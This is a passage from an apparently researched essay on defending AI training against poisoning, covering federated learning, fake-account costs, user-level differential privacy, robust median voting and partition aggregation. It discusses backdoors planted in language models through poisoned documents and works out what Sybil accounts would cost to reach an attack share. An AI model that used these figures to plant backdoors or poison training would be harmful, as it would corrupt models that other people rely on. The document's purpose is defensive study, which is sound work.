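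With plain averaging, arbitrary updates from 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on a set of images and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Poisoned data from 0.1% of devices did much less, lowering accuracy to 85.1% on the images and 85.3% on the shopping records. The researchers call plain averaging highly robust, which seems too strong given the nine-point loss on shopping records. Their case for clipping is better, because even with an attacker controlling 1% of devices, it kept the loss below one point in most tests. That was about as good as more complicated rules that need far more computing. Limiting how much data each device could use also defended effectively against poisoned data.

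These results cover only attacks that make a model generally less accurate, which honest updates of every kind counteract. The results are weak evidence about backdoors, because a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. The researchers also assume that the company has already stopped Sybil attacks. They argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its identity checks before using federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't address how much good checks can achieve.

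### The price of an identity

Many online services check a new account by sending a code to a phone number. Commercial services sell temporary access to numbers for this purpose, and a University of Cambridge index tracks their prices. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost on average $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 to 12 cents for Facebook, X, TikTok and Amazon. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

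The 450 accounts needed for one of the simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena would cost about $117 at the US price. But the service can still delete a verified account for suspicious behaviour.

Proof of personhood is meant to be harder to fake. World ID, a project of Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, uses a device called the Orb to scan a person's iris and issues a credential showing that the holder is a unique human. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 18 million people had verified themselves by June 2026. They are a small fraction of AI users, so a chatbot company that accepted feedback only from verified people would exclude most of its users. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that companies can also choose a lower level of verification.

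An iris scan can show that a real person enrolled, but not who uses the credential afterwards. In 2023, CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* described buyers in China getting scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for as little as $30. The project, then called Worldcoin, told The Block that people had received incentives to sign up for IDs that went to someone else's app. It changed its sign-up process in response, and people can reclaim an ID with another scan. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users* (2026) reported that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT claimed in April 2026 that websites were selling verified accounts from $0.50, though that claim is hard to check.

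*The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes comparing identity checks by the cost of forging one identity that the check would accept. Multiplying this cost by the number of fakes needed gives a rough cost for an attack that requires a certain share of the participants. To make up a share $s$ alongside $N$ honest participants, an attacker needs $sN/(1-s)$ fakes. With a million honest participants, an attacker would need about 52,600 fakes to reach 5%, the share that got past clipping in Bagdasaryan's tests.

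| Identity | Price of one | Cost of reaching 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, UK | $0.10 | $5,300 |
| Phone verification, US | $0.26 | $13,700 |
| World ID, 2026 claim | $0.50 | $26,300 |
| Phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | $259,000 |
| A physical phone | about $25 | $1.3 million |
| World ID, 2023 report | $30 | $1.6 million |

The identities needed for the same attack can therefore cost 300 times as much under one identity check as under another. These figures exclude the attack's other costs, and a bulk buyer might pay more or less than the listed price.

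### Language models trained by strangers

Volunteers have also begun to train large language models together over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. Most earlier projects had accepted only approved contributors. *Agora* (2026) reports another open run, in which 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics processors, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. No contributor ever had all the model's weights. Both projects produced working models, but this doesn't show what a determined attacker could have done.

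Contributors to distributed training supply computing power, so creating a fake participant costs more than buying a phone number if the system checks that everyone does the work. Like Douceur's puzzles, this check can't stop one party with a hundred computers from posing as a hundred people.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested attacks on a different kind of shared training, in which participants run reinforcement learning on their own copies of a model and exchange the answers their copies generate. In most experiments, one of four participants was malicious. Within 100 training steps, the honest participants' models had picked up the planted behaviour. An attack on mathematics answers succeeded about 90% of the time, and another more than doubled the length of answers. An attack on code was the least successful. According to the paper, the malicious share of the answers matters and the number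 of participants is irrelevant, because two malicious participants out of eight supply the same share as one out of four. In a run with 330 equal contributors, supplying a quarter of the answers would take about 83 computers.

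## User-level differential privacy as a cap on one person's influence

Clipping limits how far one participant can move a model in a single round of training, but a participant who pushes the same way in many rounds can still move it a long way. Differential privacy limits the total effect over all rounds. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect people's data by making it hard to tell from a published result whether any particular person's data was used. This also limits each person's influence, because if one person's data changed the result a lot, it would be easy to tell that their data was used.

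### The definition

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same data can lead to different models. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training method $A$ produces from the dataset $D$, and let $S$ be any set of possible models, such as all those that recommend a certain car maker. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the level of users if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one user's data,

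$$\Pr[A(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D) \in S] + \delta$$

Under user-level differential privacy, whatever a user writes can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would be without their data, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 2.7 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and almost 3,000 for an $\varepsilon$ of 8. Developers usually set $\delta$ so low that it hardly matters for a single user.

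The guarantee holds even if the user knows all the other data, as long as they can't predict the random choices in training. It also covers the model's answers, because nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken it without using the training data again. Suppose a chatbot trained without a user's data has a 0.1% chance of showing some behaviour. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding that user's data can raise the chance to at most 0.27%, and the real effect may be much smaller.

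Many researchers apply the definition to records instead of users, so that $D$ and $D'$ differ by a single email or passage. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, point out that people who contribute more records then get weaker protection. In their dataset of Enron emails, the median sender wrote two messages and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A record-level guarantee limits the effect of each message but does little to limit the combined effect of all 5,049. Someone who wants to steer a model can easily write many messages.

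### Sampling, clipping and noise

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, trained a next-word predictor with a user-level guarantee. They adapted federated learning, which already produces one update per user. Each round has four steps:

1. The server includes each user in the round at random, with the same small probability.
2. The software clips each chosen user's update to a maximum length $M$.
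3. The server adds up the clipped updates, divides by the expected number of users $m$, adds random noise and applies the result to the model.
4. An accounting program updates the total privacy loss so far, which gives $\varepsilon$ for a chosen $\delta$.

One user can shift the average by at most $M/m$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $zM/m$, where the developer chooses $z$. With $z = 1$, the noise in any given direction is typically as large as the biggest shift one user can cause. Choosing users at random also limits one user's influence, because a user the server leaves out has no effect on that round.

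The team used posts by 763,430 Reddit users, with 1,600 tokens from each. Without clipping or noise, the model predicted the next word correctly 17.62% of the time. With about 5,000 users per round and $z = 1$, estimated accuracy was 17.49%, and the guarantee after 5,000 rounds was $\varepsilon = 4.6$ with $\delta = 10^{-9}$. Reaching the same accuracy as ordinary training took about 60 times as much computing, so the team estimated the 17.49% from a model trained with the same noise but only 100 users per round. They had checked in another setting that the number of users barely affected accuracy. Strengthening the guarantee to $\varepsilon = 2.0$ lowered accuracy to 16.33%.

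An $\varepsilon$ of 4.6 is a loose cap on influence, because it lets one user raise the probability of a behaviour about a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. More honest users tighten the cap, because each user then takes part in fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues calculated that 100 million users with the same noise would give an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2, which limits the probability of the same behaviour to about 0.3%.

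### Why fake accounts undo the guarantee

The definition covers one user, but it also implies a weaker limit for several, which researchers call group privacy. Adding $k$ users one at a time multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step. If $p$ is the original probability, the new one is at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}\,p + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

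The table applies this to a behaviour with a probability of 0.1%, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$.

| Users acting together | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 | no limit (the formula gives 110%) |
| 10 | no limit (the formula gives over 2,000%) |

The training software counts accounts, so one person with ten accounts counts as ten users. Suppose an outcome has probability $p$ without a person's $k$ accounts. Ignoring $\delta$, the privacy guarantee stops limiting how likely that person can make the outcome once $k$ reaches $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$. This threshold does not depend on the number of honest users, so adding more helps only if the developer uses their numbers to achieve a lower $\varepsilon$.

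A response to an invented trigger starts with a probability much lower than 0.1%, but this adds little protection. If the probability starts at one in a trillion, the first term reaches 100% at 28 accounts. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the second term reaches 100% at 22 accounts, whatever the starting probability. At the US price for phone verification, 22 accounts would cost less than $6.

With 22 accounts, the formula no longer rules out a backdoor, but that many may not be enough to plant one. A rough calculation for the Reddit model shows why the number of accounts also matters in practice. The server would pick a given account about 33 times in 5,000 rounds. If the account pushed as hard as it could in the same direction each time, its total push would be 33 units of $M/m$. The noise partly cancels out over the rounds and typically adds up to about 71 units, so one account's push is hard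 to distinguish from it. Ten accounts would push by 330 units, and only opposing updates from honest users could then hold the model back.

### From a privacy guarantee to a bound on poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about poisoning. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Let $J(D)$ be the average cost over the randomness in training. If the attacker changes at most $k$ items, turning $D$ into $\tilde D$, and $\delta$ is zero, then

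$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\,J(D)$$

To cut the cost to a hundredth of its original value, the attacker has to change at least 47 items if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and at least five if it is 1. If the cost starts above zero, no number of changes can bring it to zero. A positive $\delta$ weakens the result, and enough changes might then bring the cost to zero. The theorem is stated in terms of items because it assumes record-level privacy. With a user-level guarantee, the same proof would apply to the number of users, however many items each one supplied.

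The team also attacked private versions of two simple statistical models. Their attacker knew all the training data and the method, but not the random noise. On 317 artificial data points with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing ten points had little effect, but the attack grew stronger as the number of changed points rose from 20 to 100. With the same $\varepsilon$, attacks on medical records from 310 patients made a classifier more likely to call a small group of abnormal spines normal. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines with $\varepsilon = 1$, changing 100 entries (6.3%) moved a poor wine's predicted quality clearly towards the top mark.

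At these values, the theorem offers almost no protection. With 100 changed items, the attacker could cut the cost under the theorem by a factor of up to 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and by a factor with 44 digits at $\varepsilon = 1$. The real attacks achieved much smaller reductions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the theorem may be too pessimistic because it ignores how the specific model learns, or that their attacks may not have been the best possible.

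In one case, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in pretraining. Against that many documents, a record-level guarantee would limit a behaviour that starts at 0.1% only if $\varepsilon$ were below 0.028. The language models described here have $\varepsilon$ values from 0.5 to 8. Under a user-level guarantee, the 250 documents would count as one contribution if they all came from one account, but as 250 if each came from a different account.

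### The loss of quality in fine-tuning

Chua's team measured how much user-level privacy worsens a model's performance by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, an older model with 125 million parameters, on 240,173 Enron emails from about 18,000 senders. The table shows perplexity on other emails (lower is better) for the method that clips each sender's average update. The last two columns follow from the definition of user-level differential privacy, ignoring $\delta$.

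| $\varepsilon$ | Perplexity | Highest probability one sender can give a 0.1% behaviour | Senders at which the limit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 0.16% | 14 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 0.27% | 7 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 2.0% | 3 |
| 8 | 28.3 | no limit | 1 |
| No noise | 18.6 | no limit | 1 |

With $\varepsilon = 8$, the model was still much worse than without noise, even though the guarantee no longer limited even a single sender's effect on such a behaviour. The loss in quality was smaller on a dataset of book summaries, where the protected unit was a book. Perplexity was 27.3 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 24.1 without noise.

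Limiting how many emails each sender contributes provides part of the cap without any noise. The most prolific Enron sender wrote 2.1% of all the emails. In one method, Chua and colleagues took up to ten emails from each sender and repeated some for those who had fewer, so everyone supplied about 0.006%, which cut the top sender's share by a factor of almost 400. The best limit depends on $\varepsilon$, because more emails per sender add variety but also require more noise. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and randomly chosen emails, five per sender gave a perplexity of 34.3, compared with 35.7 for two and 35.2 for ten.

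The researchers also examined a theoretically better algorithm that removes outlying users and adds less noise if the others closely agree. It would have needed less noise only if users' updates differed by less than a tenth of the clipping limit. In both datasets, they differed by about the full limit, and such wide differences between users are also a problem for Krum.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, worked on a larger scale. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on about 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared two ways of limiting users:

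- The developer keeps a limited number of examples from each user, trains with record-level privacy and converts the guarantee to one for users.
- The developer picks whole users at random and clips each one's average update, as McMahan's team did.

The second method usually gave better results, especially with a small $\varepsilon$ or plenty of computing power. For the first method, the best limit was close to the median number of examples per user, about 128 on Stack Overflow, which discards a lot of data from the most active users. Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in a later summary, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, that a higher limit would require adding noise to protect those few users. Both methods produced better models than no fine-tuning, so users' data was still useful with the cap in place.

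Charles and colleagues also improved the privacy accounting. Under the general formula for groups, $\varepsilon$ can grow exponentially with the number of examples per user if $\delta$ stays fixed, but they proved that it grows almost linearly. Similar reasoning should apply to the number of accounts an attacker controls, so the limit might hold against a few more accounts, but each one would still weaken it.

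The stated guarantees are unsuitable for real private data because the researchers took two shortcuts. They shuffled the data instead of sampling at random, which can give weaker privacy than the calculation assumes. In a second test, on news articles, they treated 8,759 websites as the users and calculated $\varepsilon$ as if there were ten times as many. A developer could still treat websites as users to cap each site's influence through web text, which usually has no account attached. However, the Pravda network would count as more than 190 users because each of its sites would count separately.

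User-level training is also harder to set up. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, explains that developers have to carry user IDs through the whole data pipeline and change how the software forms batches and clips updates. The guide found no well-known software library with ready-made user-level sampling.

Newer methods lose less quality, but they often protect single records rather than everything a user contributes. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fact that total noise grows with the number of weights. It uses a short private training run to find the few directions in which the weights mostly move, then adds noise only along those directions in the main training. The paper reports results close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, but its guarantee covers each training sample. *Reward-Driven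 Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies privacy to training with rewards, but its unit is the prompt, so someone who sends a hundred prompts would count a hundred times.

### Google's keyboard and VaultGemma

Google uses user-level differential privacy in its keyboard, Gboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes combining it with federated learning and secure aggregation. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty language models in use with these guarantees. Google decided to require them for all future neural language models in Gboard. Pretraining on public data helped keep the models useful.

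Xu and colleagues state the guarantees in a different measure, $\rho$, with values between 0.2 and 2. Standard results about this measure imply that $k$ users can raise a behaviour's probability from $p$ to at most

$$\exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)} - k\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\right)$$

as long as the difference inside the brackets is positive. For a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, one user can reach at most 0.9% if $\rho$ is 0.2 and 23% if it is 2. The limit disappears at six users in the stronger case and at two in the weaker one. Google chose these values for privacy, so it's no surprise that they give little protection against a group.

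The best-known general-purpose language model trained with differential privacy is VaultGemma, a Google model with one billion parameters that used it throughout pretraining instead of adding it during fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the guarantee as $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence can therefore raise the probability of a behaviour from 0.1% to at most 0.74%, and three can raise it to at most 40%. With four, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the influence. Four sequences hold roughly 3,000 words, which one person can easily write.

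Repetition weakens the guarantee further because each copy of a document counts separately, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times. Even without repetition, the 250 poisoned documents from the earlier experiment would fill about 410 sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee would not rule out such an attack, though the noise might still make it harder.

VaultGemma scored well below Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the scores were 39% and 61%. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. VaultGemma's developers compare its quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Training used about half a million sequences per step for 100,000 steps, or some 53 trillion tokens,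 a very large amount for such a small model.

In return, the developers found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised its training text, although they detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model they tested. They argue that applying differential privacy only in fine-tuning creates a false sense of security because it leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Likewise, capping the influence of each user's ratings does not limit the influence of poisoned web pages. Capping each person's influence through web pages would require knowing who wrote each page.

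### Rare but correct information

A cap on influence also limits honest users. Suppose one user knows that a widely copied instruction for a medicine is wrong, and a chatbot trained without that user's data would give the correct version 0.1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the user can raise this to at most 0.27%, however clear their evidence is. At least seven users would have to contribute the correction before the chatbot could give it 90% of the time. An attacker can open seven accounts for less than $2, but an honest person can't produce six more witnesses, so the cap may restrict the honest user more than the attacker when accounts are cheap.

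McMahan's team also suspected that noise would bias the model towards common words, because rare words get fewer updates. They counted how many of the model's top ten predictions were among the 10, 50 or 100 most frequent words, and found little change until there was enough noise to make the model worse overall. This is reassuring about ordinary vocabulary, but the model's vocabulary was limited to 10,000 words, chosen in advance for being common, so the test couldn't show what happens to a name or fact that only one user mentions.

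Newer results suggest that factual knowledge does suffer. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses FactScore, which measures the share of statements in a model's answer that a reference source supports. VaultGemma scored 43% on AI topics and 40% on science topics, compared with 52% and 50% for Gemma 3 1B. These averages don't separate rare facts from common ones, so they support the objection only indirectly.

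*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, in two simplified language-learning tasks, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy need not slow the rate at which errors fall as the data grow. It also warns that differential privacy does not address whether a model represents people fairly. More data help a model learn a pattern that many people share, but not a fact that only one person knows, because that fact still comes from a single contributor.

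Developers can get rare information to users in other ways. A chatbot can find the correction through web search, or an expert can check it and the developer can add it to a trusted dataset that has no cap. McMahan and colleagues similarly recommend starting with ordinary training on public data and using private training only for users' own text. But no cap would limit the influence of someone who gets poisoned text into the trusted dataset, so the developer has to check that dataset's sources much more carefully than it checks ordinary users.

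## Medians, partitions and other limits on a few contributors

A system can also limit the influence of a few contributors through its rule for combining what people submit, without adding the noise that differential privacy requires. The simplest such rule uses the median score, the middle one when the scores are sorted, instead of the mean.

Suppose five people score a video 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean and the median are both 6. If the person who gave it a 4 changes their score to 1,000, the mean jumps to about 205, but the median only moves to 7, the next score up. An even higher score wouldn't move the median any further. Like Krum, though, the median is only reliable if most contributors are honest.

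On a site with thousands of items, many will have few honest raters or none. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that the median gives no protection when only one person rates an item, because that person sets its score. They also proved that one vote can move the median a long way even in a large crowd, if the crowd is divided. When 50 people give a video 0 and 50 give it 10, one more vote can make the median either 0 or 10.

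### A small push for each voter

Allouah and colleagues wanted a rule under which removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most a chosen amount $L$. Their solution is a modified median. If voter $n$ gives an item the score $\theta_n$, the item's overall score is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

Each voter in effect pulls the result towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls the result back towards zero with a force of $z/L$. With $L = 0.1$, a lone voter can move an unrated item to 0.1 at most, even with a score of a million. A group of $F$ voters can move the result by at most $F \times L$, however many honest ratings the item has.

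The rule limits honest voters just as much. If four people sincerely give an item a 1, its score is only 0.4, and it takes ten such votes to reach 1. With hundreds of voters, the pull toward zero has little effect and the result is close to the ordinary median.

People also use rating scales differently, and this is harder to correct when each person rates only a few items. Stretching everyone's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest 1 would be unfair to the items rated by someone who watches only excellent videos. The full method, called Mehestan, therefore compares voters who have rated some of the same items and adjusts their scales to match. An attacker could try to exploit this by shrinking an opponent's scale until that person's preferences have almost no effect. Mehestan limits each voter's influence on the adjustments too, so that the total effect stays within $L$.

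The price is that an item needs more raters. Suppose everyone agrees about the items but uses a different scale, and any two voters have some rated items in common. Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan then recovers the shared preferences if each item has more than

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two items}}{\text{smallest gap between two items}}\right)^2$$

raters. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with $L = 0.1$ the guarantee needs more than 1,280 raters per item. Halving $L$ doubles the number. Fewer raters may well be enough in practice, since the formula gives only a number that is certain to work.

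The team also ran simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items. With $L = 0.1$, Mehestan was only slightly less accurate than a version with no limit when all voters were honest, and much more robust when some were malicious. But when voters rated very few items, it did worse than stretching each person's scores and taking the median, probably because too few voters had rated the same items.

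### How Tournesol treats unverified accounts

Tournesol is a public platform where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one should be recommended more widely. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, its co-founder Lê Nguyên Hoang, who also co-wrote *Robust Sparse Voting*, described it as a safer alternative to YouTube's own recommendations. The project was still active in May 2026, when it updated its browser extension.

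*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that has calculated the platform's scores since September 2023. The software turns each person's comparisons into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, adjusts the scales with a faster variant of Mehestan, and combines the results with $L = 0.1$.

Because the limit applies to each vote, the platform also has to deal with people who open many accounts. An account gets full trust, worth one vote, if its owner confirms an email address from an organisation that controls who gets an address. A World Health Organization address would qualify, but a Proton Mail address would not, because anyone can open several.

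Users can also vouch for each other. A fully trusted user who vouches for one stranger gives that person about 0.13 of a vote, and vouching for a thousand strangers gives them about 0.8 of a vote in total. Fake accounts can vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues proved that one fully trusted user can add at most four votes' worth of trust this way.

Tournesol's users wanted accounts without trust to count for something as well. On each video, the software therefore allows such accounts a combined extra weight of up to

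$$2 + 0.1 \times \text{the trusted raters' combined weight}$$

If 20 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, unverified raters share at most 4 votes. Four unverified raters would get a full vote each, while 400 would get a hundredth of a vote each. The rule thus allows both a fixed number of votes and a share of the total. The fixed part matters most on obscure videos. If nobody else has rated a video, fake accounts can noticeably change its score, but no number of them can move it by more than 0.2, or about 20 points on the site's public scale from −100 to 100.

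Honest newcomers share the same allowance as fake accounts. If four newcomers and 20 trusted users have rated the video and an attacker adds 396 fake accounts, the newcomers' combined weight falls from 4 votes to 0.04. The attacker can remove almost all of the newcomers' influence without outvoting the trusted users.

Tournesol also departs from the exact median, aiming instead for a level that only about 20% of the votes fall below. This favours videos that most people consider good over ones that half the community loves and the other half hates. It also makes a score easier to lower than to raise, since hostile voters need only about a fifth of the weight on a popular video. Unverified accounts can't reach a fifth by themselves once a video has 14 fully trusted raters, but they could add to genuine opposition.

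In September 2024 the platform had more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. Each comparison involves two videos and one person can make several, so a video had at most about 11 raters on average, far fewer than the 1,280 in the earlier example. With $L = 0.1$, a video also needs at least ten full votes to reach a score of 1, which the site displays as 71. Many good videos with few raters must therefore have scores close to zero. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a larger $L$ made the scores more accurate when most users were trustworthy, but a smaller $L$ was safer when many were not.

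### Many models and one vote

Medians work on scores, but most training data consist of text or images. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training example in a different way:

1. A fixed formula assigns every example to one of $k$ parts, using only the content of that example.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All $k$ models answer each question, and the most common answer wins.

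Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether an email is spam, and 650 say yes and 350 say no. Each poisoned example can turn at most one yes into a no, so after 149 of them yes would still win by at least 501 to 499. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because it amounts to deleting one example and adding another, possibly in a different part.

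The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. So a developer doesn't have to guess the trigger, which was the main difficulty with corrective training.

Partitioning the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of it. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits, small photographs in ten categories, and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of training images that an attacker could add or delete with the vote still provably classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

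| Images | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
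| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For photographs, using more parts made the result worse in both respects, because the weaker models disagreed more and the winning answer had a smaller lead.

The results were much better when the attacker could change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the developer splits only the labels among the models. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photographs was 89.0%, and at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. This is encouraging for preference data, where some attackers can only reverse ratings, but none of these studies tested it on such data.

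More honest data does help with this defence. If a dataset doubles, the developer can double the number of parts and keep each part the same size. The models are then about as accurate as before, but the winning answer's lead doubles, and so does the number of poisoned examples the vote can withstand. An attacker who could otherwise succeed with a fixed number of poisoned examples would need a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs $n$ clean examples to learn a task, even the best defence can protect a dataset of $N$ examples against only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is right, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as it uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples.

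### Why language models are a poor fit

To be guaranteed against 250 poisoned documents, an answer would need to lead by more than 500 votes, for example 751 of 1,000 models against 249. The guarantee assumes that a single document can take over a model, so the real protection might be much stronger. If each model took about 250 documents to corrupt, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need at least 125,000 to control half of the 1,000 models.

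But 1,000 language models trained this way would be very weak. The largest model in that experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those among 1,000 models would give each one 260 million, enough for about 13 million parameters at the same ratio of text to model size. A model that small can barely write coherent text, and voting can't supply knowledge that none of the models has. The developer could make each model larger, but would then have to run 1,000 large models for every answer.

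Voting is also awkward for open-ended text, because two good models rarely write the same paragraph and there may be no most common answer. The models could vote on each token instead, but the winning token would often have only a small lead where several words fit equally well, and an attacker would need to change only one important word. Levine and Feizi's proof also requires that training on the same data always produce exactly the same model, which is difficult to arrange on thousands of chips.

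The method is more promising for reward models because they produce scores, and a developer could take the median score of several models. The developer could also assign data to the models by account or website instead of by content. A person using one account would then affect only one model, however many ratings they submitted, but someone with a thousand accounts would still affect all of them.

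### Raters who exaggerate

The attackers so far wanted something harmful or false, but ordinary raters may also misstate their preferences to get a model that suits them better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) is an entirely theoretical study of whether preference training can be strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting.

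One of its examples has two raters. In a version with invented details, the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness. Answer style A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, the system chooses A because it gives them more total satisfaction, 1 compared with 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the system chooses B. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

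Even with more raters, a single dishonest one can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case where everyone else mildly prefers the same option. The dishonest rater slightly prefers a different option, and claims a very strong preference for a quality that option happens to have but nobody really cares about. The system then chooses that option, and the dishonest rater gains a tiny amount while the others lose nearly everything. A rater can convey such a strong preference by choosing the same way every time, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates a large difference in score from consistent choices.

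The example is contrived because the liar has to claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. It also concerns research methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately, whereas developers usually train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual method resembles a Borda count, which also rewards dishonest voting. But their result doesn't show how far one rater could shift a commercial chatbot.

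Their remedy is to estimate how much each rater values each quality and take the median for each quality separately. If three raters value brevity at 1, 0.5 and −0.2, the median is 0.5, and it remains 0.5 even if the first rater claims 100. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the answers that do best under the least favourable plausible medians.

The proof requires that the model can adjust each quality independently. Each median then only determines whether the model should show more or less of one quality, so a user gains nothing by exaggerating a preference, and pretending to have the opposite one can only backfire. In real answers, the qualities aren't independent. Adding a warning makes an answer longer, and a joke may make it less clear.

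Without that assumption, there is a strict trade-off between strategyproofness and average satisfaction. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are three or more possible outcomes, the only strategyproof voting rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Kleine Buening and colleagues extended this to preference training, including methods that involve chance. They proved that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. For a team of 40 raters, like the one that worked on InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. In the worst case, each rater has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. The second choice would please all 40, but a system that follows one rater picks that person's favourite and pleases only them.

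Even when the assumption holds, the median method is only approximately strategyproof, because a system can't know anyone's preferences exactly from a limited number of comparisons. If each rater makes $n$ comparisons and there are $d$ qualities, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss in average satisfaction is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

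apart from constants and smaller factors. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term where it was. This suits a small team of paid raters better than millions of users who each click a few times.

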